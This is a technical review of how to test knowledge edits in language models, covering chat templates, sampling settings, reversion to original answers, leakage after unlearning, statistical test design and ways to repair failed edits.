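*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* tested the effects of a chat template and a preceding sentence. Its benchmark, CHED, puts a sentence before each edit prompt, often one that hints at the original answer. For an edit that moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, the sentence might be about a new iPhone case. Without the template, the sentence and the unfinished edit prompt form one string. With the template, the sentence is the user's message and the edit prompt opens the assistant's turn.

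An answer by Llama-3-8B-Instruct counted as a success if its first ten tokens included the new answer and left out the original. The last two columns replace the hint with a random sentence:

| Success (%) | Hint, bare | Hint, template | Random sentence, bare | Random sentence, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.5 | 73.9 | 92.4 | 87.4 |
| PMET | 66.0 | 54.2 | 71.8 | 66.2 |
| JEEP | 62.6 | 56.7 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
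| EMMET | 93.1 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| CoRE | 93.8 | 84.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 |

PMET and JEEP are editing methods related to MEMIT. CoRE, the paper's own method, puts a wider range of sentences before the prompt when computing each edit and penalises differences in the model's internal states across those sentences.

No condition has the template without an added sentence, so the random sentences come closest to showing the effect of the template alone. With MEMIT, the template lowered success by 5.0 points after a random sentence, and by 5.4 and 3.7 points in two other sets of random sentences. It lowered success by 12.6 points after a hint at the original answer. More than half of that drop depends on the sentence's content, so it would be misleading to report all 12.6 points as the effect of a chat template.

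The template may make hints stronger because the model pays more attention to a user's words. After MEMIT edits, the word that hinted at the original answer received the most attention in its sentence in about 59% of bare prompts and 70% of templated ones. The unedited model showed a similar increase, so the edit did not cause it. The paper suggests that training models to please users makes them focus too much on what users write.

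The effect also depends on the editor. The template made almost no difference to EMMET after a random sentence, but this is not a good sign, because an edit that makes the new answer come up nearly everywhere will also survive a change of format. In the paper's main test, the model gave only 14.7% correct answers about neighbouring facts after editing with EMMET, down from 48.1% before.

These tests keep the exact edit prompt, so they leave out the user's question and the model's own opening words, which are both part of normal chat use. They also don't count reversions, so the 26.1% of MEMIT answers that failed after a templated hint is only an upper limit on reversion within the first ten tokens.

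Ten tokens is also very short for a chat answer. In its main results, the paper applied the same rule to the first 50 tokens, and MEMIT's success after a bare hint was 72.7%, compared with 86.5% for ten tokens. A longer window can lower the score only if the original answer appears in the extra text. If the two tests used the same edits and sentences, it appeared there in at least about 14% of answers. Some of these mentions are harmless. In one printed example, an edited model gives Jalil Lespert's mother tongue as Dutch, as intended, and adds that he understands French, the original answer. In another, an edited model first says that people in Colombia understand English, then that the official language is Spanish.

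### What toolkits and published tests use

Many researchers use the software package EasyEdit to run and compare editors. Its introductory example passes bare questions, such as "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", to the editor with no step that adds a template, so anyone who follows it with a chat model will edit on plain strings. EasyEdit's original evaluation uses teacher forcing. In March 2025 the package added Yang and colleagues' realistic test, but free generation and a chat template are separate choices.

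Other tools make the template an explicit setting. FastEdit, a smaller editing package, has a template option in its editing command, which its example sets to "default". In lm-evaluation-harness, the user turns the template on with a flag. A tester who edits with one program and tests with another can easily use the template in one step and accidentally omit it in the other.

A model's name in a results table doesn't show whether the researchers used its chat template. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, but its main results come from prompts without a template. Yang and colleagues likewise gave Llama-2-7b-chat the bare question in their conventional test. These scores measure how chat models complete plain text, which few of their users ask them to do. A report on a chat model should therefore state which format was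 used for the edit and which for the test, and include any system message in full.

### Chat and reasoning models in 2026

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, tested edits in conditions closer to ordinary chat use. They made 1,000 edits in succession in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then used a system prompt to tell the model to reason step by step before answering. The model generated text until it stopped on its own, and GPT-4.1 judged the whole output. They ran the existing editing methods through EasyEdit with its default settings, so these edits were probably computed on text without a chat template and then tested with one.

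On zsRE, Llama gave the new answer to only 16.6% of the edited questions after FT-M and 18.7% after AlphaEdit. This design can't separate the template's effect from the effects of the reasoning and the accumulated edits. Damage to the model clearly contributed to AlphaEdit's low score, since accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 38.6% to 6.3%.

A further experiment suggests that the edited models still had many of the new answers in their weights but failed to use them when they wrote at length. Li and colleagues trained the edited models with reinforcement learning, which has a model write several full answers to each question and favours the better ones. Success rose to 62.9% for FT-M and 50.4% for AlphaEdit. The same training raised the unedited model's success only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the training had not just taught the facts from scratch.

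Li and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They used only their own editor, EtCon, which combines fine-tuning with this reinforcement learning. It succeeded on 88.6% of the edited zsRE questions but only 53.5% of the reworded ones. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), which also trains models to reason with edited facts, likewise reports its results as success rates.

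None of these studies of templates and reasoning reports reversion separately, but Li and colleagues describe clear cases of it. In one, an edit changed the citizenship of the football coach Fernando Santos from Portugal to the United States. The model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was Portugal. In the final answer field, it wrote "United States of America", followed by a correction saying that he was Portuguese. This model was trained with a version of EtCon that left out the reward for consistency between the reasoning and the answer. Removing that reward lowered success on CounterFact from 67.1% to 51.6%, and Li and colleagues report that the model often stated the new answer and immediately retracted it.

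A program that searched for "United States" would count the Santos answer as a success. For a reasoning model, the tester should therefore save both the reasoning and the final answer and label them separately. If the reasoning names only Portugal and the final answer names only the United States, the edit has changed the answer the user sees, but the model still retrieves the original fact while reasoning.

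## Sampling the answer instead of taking the most likely one

Most tests of edited models, including HalluEditBench and the study by Yang and colleagues, use greedy decoding. Chat services usually draw each token at random instead, so someone who asks twice for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue may get the edited answer, "English", the first time and the original answer, "French", the second. A greedy test can't detect this because it shows only which answer ranks first, not the residual probability (the probability the edited model still gives to the original answer).

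### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Before choosing a token, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a raw score zᵢ, called a logit. Temperature, written T, divides these scores before the model turns them into probabilities:

p_T(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, this gives the model's ordinary probabilities pᵢ. Any other temperature raises them to a power and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

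p_T(i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which makes the most likely token even more likely relative to the others. A temperature above 1 reduces its advantage. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Top-k and top-p sampling remove unlikely tokens before the draw. If K is the set of tokens that remain, then

p(i) = pᵢ / Σ_{j in K} pⱼ for tokens in K, and 0 for all others.

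With top-k, K holds the k most probable tokens, so top-k 1 is the same as greedy decoding. With top-p, K is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the chosen threshold, so its size changes from one generated token to the next. Software usually applies the temperature before removing tokens.

### One distribution under different settings

An edited model might give "English" a probability of 0.80, "French" 0.12 and four other languages 0.02 each. If r is the share of answers that revert, the chance of at least one reversion in ten independent answers is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰.

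| Setting | New answer (%) | Original answer (%) | Other (%) | At least one reversion in ten answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 97.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Temperature 1 | 80 | 12 | 8 | 72 |
| Temperature 2 | 49.5 | 19.2 | 31.3 | 88 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 87 | 13 | 0 | 75 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.75 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2.2% at temperature 0.5 is 0.12² / (0.80² + 0.12² + 4 × 0.02²), or 0.0144 / 0.656.

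Top-p 0.9 makes reversion slightly more common, because it removes the four other languages but keeps "French". At any threshold up to 0.80, only "English" is kept, so the model never reverts. Increasing the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 raises the reversion rate from 0% to 13%.

The settings also interact. Top-p 0.9 alone gives "French" a 13% probability, but combined with temperature 0.5 it removes "French" completely, because "English" then has a probability of 97.6% before the cutoff. A reversion rate from a sampled test means little unless the tester reports the temperature, top-k and top-p.

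A very high temperature does not make the test for reversion stricter. Between temperatures 1 and 2, "French" gains about 7 points and the other languages gain 23. The share of "French" peaks just below 20% at a temperature of about 3 and then falls towards one in six, as all six answers become equally likely. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the extra answers would mostly be gibberish.

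### How much reversion a pairwise success allows

A model that gives the new answer, "English", a probability of 0.51 and the original, "French", 0.49 passes the pairwise test and every greedy test, because the new answer is more probable. Sampled at temperature 1, it still reverts to the original in 49% of answers. A model that passes the pairwise test always reverts in less than half of its answers at this temperature, because the original has the smaller of two probabilities that add up to at most 1.

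Even this limit applies only to one exact wording of the original answer. If the edited answer "English" has a probability of 0.40, and the original answer is split between "French" at 0.35 and "the French language" at 0.25, the edit passes the pairwise test but reverts in 60% of samples.

The same reasoning applies to published averages. ROME's pairwise score of 96.4% on CounterFact's paraphrases is compatible with any reversion rate from 0% to almost 52% at temperature 1, counting exact wordings only. The upper end is very unlikely, since it would require a near tie on every successful prompt and certain reversion on all the others.

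### When the first token decides the rest

A model samples an answer of several tokens one token at a time. Suppose an edit moves Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but "Illinois" keeps a probability of 0.12 as the first token. After "Illinois", "Institute" has a probability of 0.95 and "of Technology" is nearly certain, so the full original answer has a probability of about 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.114. The edit prevents the original answer almost entirely by making "Illinois" less likely, because once that token is sampled, the rest will probably follow.

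In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained to forget certain facts. Greedy decoding never chose the first token of the forgotten answer, but when sampling produced that token, the remaining tokens of the answer became much more likely.

A chat model's first token often isn't part of the answer. Suppose an edited model starts with "English" 70% of the time, "French" 4% and "She" 26%, and half of the sentences starting with "She" go on to name French. The model then reverts in 4% + 13% = 17% of its answers, although the probability of "French" as the first token is only 4%. A tester with access to the probabilities should still sample complete answers, unless the prompt forces the model to name the language immediately.

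Longer answers also give the model more chances to revert, even after it has given the new answer. If each of five further sentences had a 3% chance of mentioning French, about 14% of the answers would do so.

### Rank and logit of the original answer after editing

In *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited Llama-2-7B-chat in context, by stating the new fact in the prompt. They recorded the logit and rank of the first token of both the new and the original answer, with and without that statement. The new answer's logit usually rose sharply, while the original's stayed about the same or fell somewhat.

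The paper prints four cases, each with a question that requires both the edited fact and a second fact. In the last case, the prompt states that the official language of France is English, and the question asks for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. The final column below, calculated from the logits, gives the chance that a model sampling at temperature 1 picks the original answer, given that it picks either the original or the new one: 1 / (1 + exp(z_new − z_original)).

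| Original and new answer | Original: logit | Original: rank | New: logit | New: rank | Chance of the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Italian | 20.2 → 19.9 | 1 → 2 | 10.5 → 20.2 | 25 → 1 | 42 |
| United States, Bulgaria | 16.6 → 12.2 | 1 → 4 | 5.6 → 18.5 | 186 → 1 | 0.2 |
| Europe, Australia | 27.4 → 22.7 | 1 → 1 | 13.7 → 18.1 | 12 → 3 | 99 |
| French, English | 19.3 → 17.6 | 1 → 1 | 12.2 → 17.1 | 4 → 2 | 63 |

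Bi and colleagues class the first two cases as successes and the last two as failures. Under greedy decoding, a small difference in logits can make an edit a complete success or a complete failure. With sampling, the first and last cases are much more alike. The successful edit to "Italian" would go back to "English" in 42% of these draws, and the failed edit to "English" would give the new answer in 37%.

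Bi and colleagues attribute failed edits to a very small remaining gap between the two answers. This explanation fits the last case, where "French" leads by 0.516, but not the third, where "Europe" leads by 4.6, which makes it about 100 times as probable as "Australia".

### Contrastive decoding

To close such gaps, Bi and colleagues propose a decoding rule that runs the model twice for every token, once with the new fact in the prompt and once without it. The rule then scores each token v by

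score(v) = log p_edited(v) − γ · log p_unedited(v),

where γ sets the strength of the correction. A token that is likely even without the edit loses points, and one that is likely only because of the edit keeps them. The rule considers only tokens whose probability with the edit is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Otherwise, it could promote an absurd word just because the unedited model found it even less likely. A further step raises the scores of words related to the new fact.

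In the French case, "French" leads "English" by 0.516 with the edit and by 7.055 without it. If γ is 1, "English" therefore comes out ahead by 7.055 − 0.516 = 6.539, even without the further step. Any γ above about 0.07 would reverse the order.

On MQuAKE-3K, whose questions need several facts, the method raised IKE's accuracy from 85.4% to 91.3% with Llama-2-7B-chat and from 31.6% to 54.7% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge* (2024) reports that edited models' token probabilities stay close to the unedited model's on questions that require reasoning from the new fact, and it recommends a similar approach, amplifying the edit during decoding.

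Contrastive decoding changes only how the software picks a token. The original answer keeps its probability in the model and can return when someone uses an ordinary decoder. A test has to use the decoder that users will get. If the goal is to delete a fact from a model whose weights are public, the tester should also run the model with plain sampling.

### What the probabilities should be after an edit

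A residual probability above zero isn't always a fault. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compared an edited language model with a Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. They trained a small, 83-million-parameter language model on sentences about an artificial world of 100,000 facts. Some of these facts affect others, such as where people studied and which occupation they are likely to have. The researchers then edited facts by LoRA fine-tuning and measured the average difference between the two models' probabilities.

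| | Edited fact, before | Edited fact, after | Linked fact, before | Linked fact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in probability | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Top answer correct (%) | 90 | 100 | 97 | 1 |

These figures cover the edits that should have changed the answer to a linked fact. Across all edits, the error on the edited fact fell from 0.23 to 0.05. One edit moved Grace Stone Coates's education to a university in San Salvador, which in this world made politician her most likely occupation. The edited model learned the university but not the change of occupation.

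The model probably kept its original answers about most of the linked facts, but those answers don't count as reversions. The averages don't show how much probability the model still gave to the original answer for the edited fact.

In some of these test cases, Hase and colleagues gave the new fact just enough weight to bring its correct probability to 0.95. A model that matched this probability perfectly would still give a different answer in about one of 20 draws at temperature 1. Someone who wants the new answer every time could get it by lowering the temperature, without a stronger edit.

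Hase and colleagues also point out that a model's output can show uncertainty in two ways. The model can give "English" a probability of 0.80, or it can write "English, I am 80% sure" with probability 1. The residual probability reflects only the first kind, so a tester has to read the answers to find the second.

### Rewording and sampling together

The original answer may have very little probability left on the exact edit prompt. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The probability of "Apple" reached 0.992, while that of "Microsoft" fell from 0.258 to below 0.001. At temperature 1, the chance of seeing "Microsoft" at least once in ten draws would be less than 1%. Across 50 such edits, the new answer's probability averaged more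 than 0.99, partly because Wen and Zhang continued each edit until its training error was very low.

Wen and Zhang conclude from results on the edit prompts that ROME erases the earlier knowledge well. However, rewording a prompt can weaken the edit and leave the original answer much more probable.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) combined rewording with sampling in an early test, reported in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*. They used 587 CounterFact facts and 454 zsRE facts that GPT-J answered correctly before editing, all with single-token answers. In the main test, they tried to delete each fact by using ROME to replace its answer with the word "dummy". A paraphrasing model then wrote four rewordings of the edit prompt, and they sampled five answers to each from the edited model. The original answer was among these 20 candidates for 29% of the CounterFact facts.

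They also tested edits that replaced the original with a false answer, as in most editing research:

| Original answer among 20 candidates (%) | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, replaced by "dummy" | 29.0 | 13.0 |
| ROME, replaced by a false answer | 20.1 | 10.4 |
| MEMIT, replaced by "dummy" | 49.3 | 29.3 |
| MEMIT, replaced by a false answer | 36.4 | 32.6 |

MEMIT's results may be worse partly because its edits were weaker. On CounterFact, ROME achieved 99.6% of the possible increase in the probability of "dummy", while MEMIT achieved 87.5%.

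These percentages are the share of facts recovered at least once, not the share of answers that were reversions. In the first row, reversions could make up anywhere from 1.5% of all answers, if each recovered fact came back only once in its 20 answers, to 29%, if each came back every time. Some hits may be lucky guesses, especially for relations with few plausible answers, such as the continent a place is on.

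Patil and colleagues also tried to prevent recovery by including five paraphrases in the edit. This left 29.3% of facts recoverable with ROME on CounterFact, compared with 22.8% when they minimised the original answer's probability on the edit prompt alone. The paraphrases helped only if the test used exactly the same ones. Stronger edits lowered the recovery rate but changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

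Someone with access to the model's weights can find the original answer without sampling. Patil and colleagues converted the model's internal states at five middle layers into token probabilities and took the top four tokens from each layer. After ROME replaced the original answers with false ones, the original was among these 20 tokens for 99.2% of facts in the CounterFact dataset and 20.7% in the zsRE dataset.

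Some prompts can bring the original answer back without repeated sampling. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that, after AlphaEdit edits, placing a summary of the original answer before the question did this in more than 70% of cases. The test set was selected for such failures.

Greedy tests can also rank editors in the wrong order. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edited OLMo-7B to stop it reproducing 634 passages it had memorised. With greedy decoding, their own method left 14.5% of the passages recoverable and an earlier method, REVS, left 12.6%. They then generated 21 outputs per passage using greedy decoding, sampling and beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, and counted a passage as recoverable if any output reproduced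 it. By this measure, their method left 24.5% recoverable and REVS left 32.0%. These edits suppress 20-token passages rather than install new answers, so the percentages don't carry over to edited facts. But the ranking of fact editors under greedy decoding could change in the same way.

### How leakage grows with repeated draws

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how the risk of revealing a forgotten fact rises with the number of sampled answers. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. If each answer either gives the fact or doesn't, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers gives it.

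A tester can estimate the same quantity for an edited fact. If c of n sampled answers revert, the estimate for k draws is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With six reversions in 50 answers, the estimate for ten draws is 76%. Inserting the observed rate of 12% into 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ gives 72%, but that shortcut is too low on average when r itself is an estimate.

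Reisizadeh and colleagues studied unlearning, which trains a model to lose knowledge. This differs from replacing a fact, because there is no particular new answer to install. They drew 200 answers to each question about a set of invented authors, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. The table shows the share of questions with at least one leaking answer:

| | 1 draw | 8 draws | 128 draws |
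|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods. RULE-GradDiff, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples the model during training and adds any leaking answers to the material the model should forget.

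The last row is a control model that never saw the facts. It still "leaked" 62.2% of them within 128 draws, presumably by guessing, and BLUR-NPO leaked less. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but the control suggests that much of the apparent leakage at 128 draws is guesswork. In another example, bus route 666 is renumbered 669. The retrained model, which had not seen the article, also produced "669" in the most revealing of its 64 answers.

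Testers of edited facts rarely have a retrained model to compare against, but they can use how often an unrelated answer appears as a baseline instead. In the distribution where "French" has a probability of 0.12, the original answer appears at least once in ten draws 72% of the time, and a given unrelated language does so 18% of the time. With 128 draws, these figures rise to almost 100% and 92%, so checking whether an answer appears at least once can hardly distinguish a reversion from a guess. The share of individual draws that give the original answer doesn't have this problem and belongs in the report alongside any figure for repeated draws.

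The growth with k also shows that NPO leaks often on some questions and hardly ever on others. Eight draws reveal 47.6% of the facts, but would reveal 84% if every question leaked with a probability of 20.6%. Edited facts could behave in the same way. If every fact reverts in 12% of answers, ten draws will bring back 72% of the facts, and a lower temperature helps. If 12% of the facts always revert and the rest never do, ten draws will bring back only 12%, and a lower temperature doesn't help.

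Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that top-p mattered more than temperature. Leakage barely grew with repeated draws at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but it grew at temperature 0.2 with no top-p limit. The comparison is somewhat uneven. Top-p 0.2 is close to greedy decoding at any temperature, because it keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2. The result doesn't show that changing top-p from 0.9 to 0.95 matters more than changing temperature from 0.5 to 1.

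### Evidence on temperature

No published study seems to measure how often edited facts revert at different temperatures. Recent editing papers still mostly avoid sampling. *HoReN* (2026) scores answers from greedy decoding, and *KLOD* (2026) uses teacher forcing. *In-Context Editing* (2024) compares temperatures from 0.1 to 100, but these appear to apply to the text its editor samples during training, not to the edited model's answers.

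The closest test design is in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026). Sun, Zhang and colleagues edited models to write code with fewer security flaws, then drew 25 completions per prompt at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, with top-p 0.95, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. With these settings, the invented Darrieux model would never revert at 0.1 or 0.4 but would revert in 8.5% of answers at 0.8, so sampling only at 0.4 would miss the problem.

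Sun and colleagues discard duplicate completions before calculating the share of secure code, but a reversion test has to count repeated short answers. If 22 of 25 answers are "English" and three are "French", removing duplicates leaves one of each and raises the measured reversion rate from 12% to 50%.

The unedited model needs the same sampling test as the edited one. Wen and Zhang selected facts for which the original answer's probability was at least 0.1 higher than that of any other next token, so greedy decoding would always choose it. That answer's average probability was still only about 0.41 in GPT-2 XL and 0.47 in Llama-3-8B. If an edited GPT-2 XL gives the original answer in 12% of samples, that is about 29% of the unedited model's rate. Some of the remaining probability may belong to words such as "the" that lead to the same answer, which is another reason to sample complete answers.

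Temperature can have little effect on an unedited model's average accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four unedited models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. So if an edited model does much worse at temperature 1 than with greedy decoding, the edit is a plausible cause. But the models answered few of these questions completely (about 16% for one of them), and a stable average can hide gains and losses on individual questions.

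For one-token answers, a tester who has the probabilities at temperature 1 can calculate the reversion rate for any temperature, top-k or top-p without sampling at each setting. Longer answers require sampling at each setting, and detecting a rare reversion takes many samples. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversion, a tester needs 24 answers if the true rate is 12%, and 135 if it is 2.2%.

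## Running the whole test and repairing an edit that fails it

A complete test asks about every fact in several forms and puts the same questions to the unedited model. One workable size is 200 facts, six forms of question and 21 answers to each question, one from greedy decoding and 20 sampled at the settings users will have. For the Darrieux edit, the forms are:

| Form | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Edit prompt | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is |
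| Reworded statement | Danielle Darrieux's first language was |
| Open question | What was Danielle Darrieux's first language? |
| Open question, template | The same question, sent as a user's message |
| Multiple choice | The same question with English, Italian, French and "not sure" as options |
| Yes or no | "Is English Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?" and, in a fresh conversation, the same question about French |

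The yes-or-no form takes two questions, so each fact needs seven prompts. That makes 200 × 7 × 21 = 29,400 answers from each model. The test then runs as follows:

1. Put every prompt to the unedited model. A fact counts in a given form only if the model gives the original answer under greedy decoding and in at least 18 of the 20 samples.
2. Make each edit on a fresh copy of the model, so that damage from other edits can't pass for reversion.
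3. Put the same prompts to the edited copy, with the same settings.
4. Label each answer as new, original, both or neither, and read the apparent reversions by hand.
5. If the finished model will hold all 200 edits at once, make them all in one copy and repeat the test.

Different facts should get different rewordings, so that the average covers dozens of wordings instead of one. For multiple-choice questions, each of the four option orders gets five of the 20 samples.

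### The share of answers and the share of facts

If 120 of the 4,000 sampled answers in one form revert (3%), they could come from six facts that revert every time or from 120 facts (60% of the facts) that revert once each. A tester should therefore report the share of answers that revert and the share of facts that revert at least once, along with the number of draws per fact.

The 20 answers about one fact are not independent evidence about the editor. If the Darrieux edit failed, most of her answers will be "French", and the last 19 add little to the first. The interval should therefore treat each fact as one observation. If rᵢ is the share of answers about fact i that revert, r̄ is the average of these shares over n facts and s is their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

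r̄ ± 1.96 · s / √n.

If 180 of 200 edited facts never revert, ten revert in 2 of 20 answers and ten revert in 16 of 20, the average reversion rate is 4.5%. The standard deviation across facts, s, is 0.175, which gives a 95% interval of 2.1% to 6.9%. Treating all 4,000 answers as independent would give an interval of 3.9% to 5.1%, about a quarter as wide. In this example, halving the number of facts would widen the correct interval by 41%, compared with about 1% for halving the number of samples per fact.

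When only a handful of facts revert, a bootstrap is safer than the formula, which is unreliable and can give a lower limit below zero. The tester draws 200 facts at random from the 200 tested, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers about each fact together, then calculates the reversion rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. To compare two forms of question, the tester should first take the difference between them for each fact, since the same facts appear in both.

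### No reversion in 20 draws

A fact that never reverts in 20 draws may still revert fairly often. If its true rate is r, the chance of seeing no reversion is (1 − r)²⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139,

so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 draws.

The result for a whole set of facts is more informative. If none of 200 randomly chosen facts reverts in 20 draws each, then at 95% confidence at most about 1.5% of such facts would revert at least once in 20 draws. The test would also have detected a low reversion rate shared by every fact, because at 1% per answer about 36 of the 200 facts would revert at least once.

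### Reading a results table

These invented results are for an edit computed from a bare statement, without the chat template:

| Form | Facts counted | Greedy, original (%) | Sampled, new (%) | Sampled, original (%) | Sampled, both or neither (%) | Facts that revert at least once in 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 200 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reworded statement | 200 | 5 | 77.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 10 |
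| Open question | 200 | 5 | 80.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 55 |
| Open question, template | 180 | 20 | 69 | 22 | 9 | 83 |
| Multiple choice | 160 | 25 | 60 | 28 | 12 | 92 |
| Yes or no | 150 | 8 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 59 |

**Edit prompt.** The editor did what it was told to do. Someone who tested only this wording would report 99% success.

On the reworded statement, one in five failures is a reversion. The reversions come from 20 facts, distributed as in the interval example above. Ten of those facts revert most of the time, and a new edit for each would remove most of the reversions.

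**Open question.** Greedy decoding gives the same 5% as on the line above, but more than half of the facts revert in at least one sample. Ten facts revert under greedy decoding, and for about 100 others the original answer kept enough probability to be sampled occasionally.

The **open question with the template** has the same wording as the previous line, but reversion is about three times as common. Before attributing the difference to the template, the tester should recalculate the previous line using only the 180 facts counted in both.

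On multiple-choice questions, the model picks French in 28% of answers, but it also picks Italian in 8% (part of the 12%), so only about 20 points are likely to be real reversions. The 92% in the last column is weak evidence of reversion, because at 8% per draw, a guess would appear at least once in 20 draws for about 81% of facts.

On yes-or-no questions, the model reverts cleanly 10% of the time, saying yes only to French. Another 35% of the time, it says yes to both languages, which the table counts under "both or neither". It therefore says yes to French 45% of the time.

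### Choosing a repair

| Where the original answer returns | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Only in questions | The edit covers statements only | Add questions to the wordings used for the edit |
| Only under the template | The edit and the users have different formats | Compute the edit through the template |
| Only when sampling | The original answer is a close second | Lower the temperature or top-p |
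| Everywhere except the edit prompt | The edit depends on one wording | Train on many wordings, or use one of the methods below |
| Everywhere | The edit never took hold | Check the editor's settings, then change editor |

In the invented results, the template is the first thing to fix, because it accounts for a large jump and matching the formats takes almost no effort. If the model reverts only when sampling, contrastive decoding is another option, unless the edit was meant to delete the fact. If the original answer comes back mainly in multiple choice, GLIME is an option because it did better on that format than the other editors in its study.

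### Editing on several wordings at once

Training on paraphrases is the oldest of these repairs. In 2021, *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* compared editors trained with and without them. Training with paraphrases raised accuracy on automatically generated paraphrases by more than 70% for a fact-checking model and more than 30% for a question-answering model. With or without paraphrases, the edits themselves succeeded equally often and the models kept their other predictions equally well.

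*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) uses a substitute that needs fewer resources. It fine-tunes the model on each edit prompt, on copies of the prompt with random text in front, and on facts that should stay the same. This should help when other text precedes the question, but the copies don't reword the question. The paper also tried training the model directly to prefer the new answer to the original, and found no further benefit. Neither study counts reversions separately.

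Gao and colleagues went much further in a comparison for their own method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 30 wordings of the question for each of 341 deliberately false facts from MQuAKE, and on 56 wordings for each of the more realistic updates in FictBio. The table gives the MQuAKE results. "Other facts" are unedited facts about the same subjects, and the unedited model scored 96.5% on them.

| Success (%) | Reworded, direct answer | Reworded, told to reason | Other facts, direct answer | Other facts, told to reason |
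|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 72.0 | 28.3 | 76.1 | 80.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 30 wordings | 100 | 98.1 | 52.7 | 68.9 |
| Stories, trained on answers | 96.6 | 73.5 | 83.3 | 91.9 |
| Stories, trained on reasoning | not tested | 96.7 | not tested | 87.1 |

Fine-tuning on many wordings nearly eliminated failures on new wordings, where at most 1.9% of answers could have been reversions. But the model then got almost half of the other facts wrong when it answered directly. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse. Its accuracy on other facts fell from 97.1% to 14.8%, and to 20.1% after the FictBio updates. A tester who checked only paraphrases would have missed this damage and judged fine-tuning the best repair available.

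The 98.1% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the fine-tuned model often answered without reasoning, even when told to reason. In one of the few cases where it did reason, the edit had made Shakespeare the author of *Doctor Faustus*. The model named Shakespeare, then expressed doubt and went back to Marlowe.

Rewording a question is also different from changing its format. Gao and colleagues rewrote reasoning questions in several forms, including fill-in-the-blank, true-or-false and multiple choice, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.2%. They report one average for all the forms, which could hide a weakness in multiple choice alone.

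### Training on background stories

The story method, from February 2026, is meant to make a model use a new fact instead of only reciting it. For each fact, another language model writes a short news report explaining how the fact came about. The model being edited then writes a few dozen questions that nobody could answer without the fact. If the fact is that McDonald's has a new chief executive, one question is what slogan that person's company uses.

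A copy of the model with the story in its prompt, the teacher, answers the questions. A second copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, with the story missing from its prompt 90% of the time. Training minimises

D_KL( p_teacher(answer | story, question) ‖ p_student(answer | question) ),

which is zero when the student gives every possible answer the same probability as the teacher does. The student can learn either the teacher's final answers alone or its reasoning as well.

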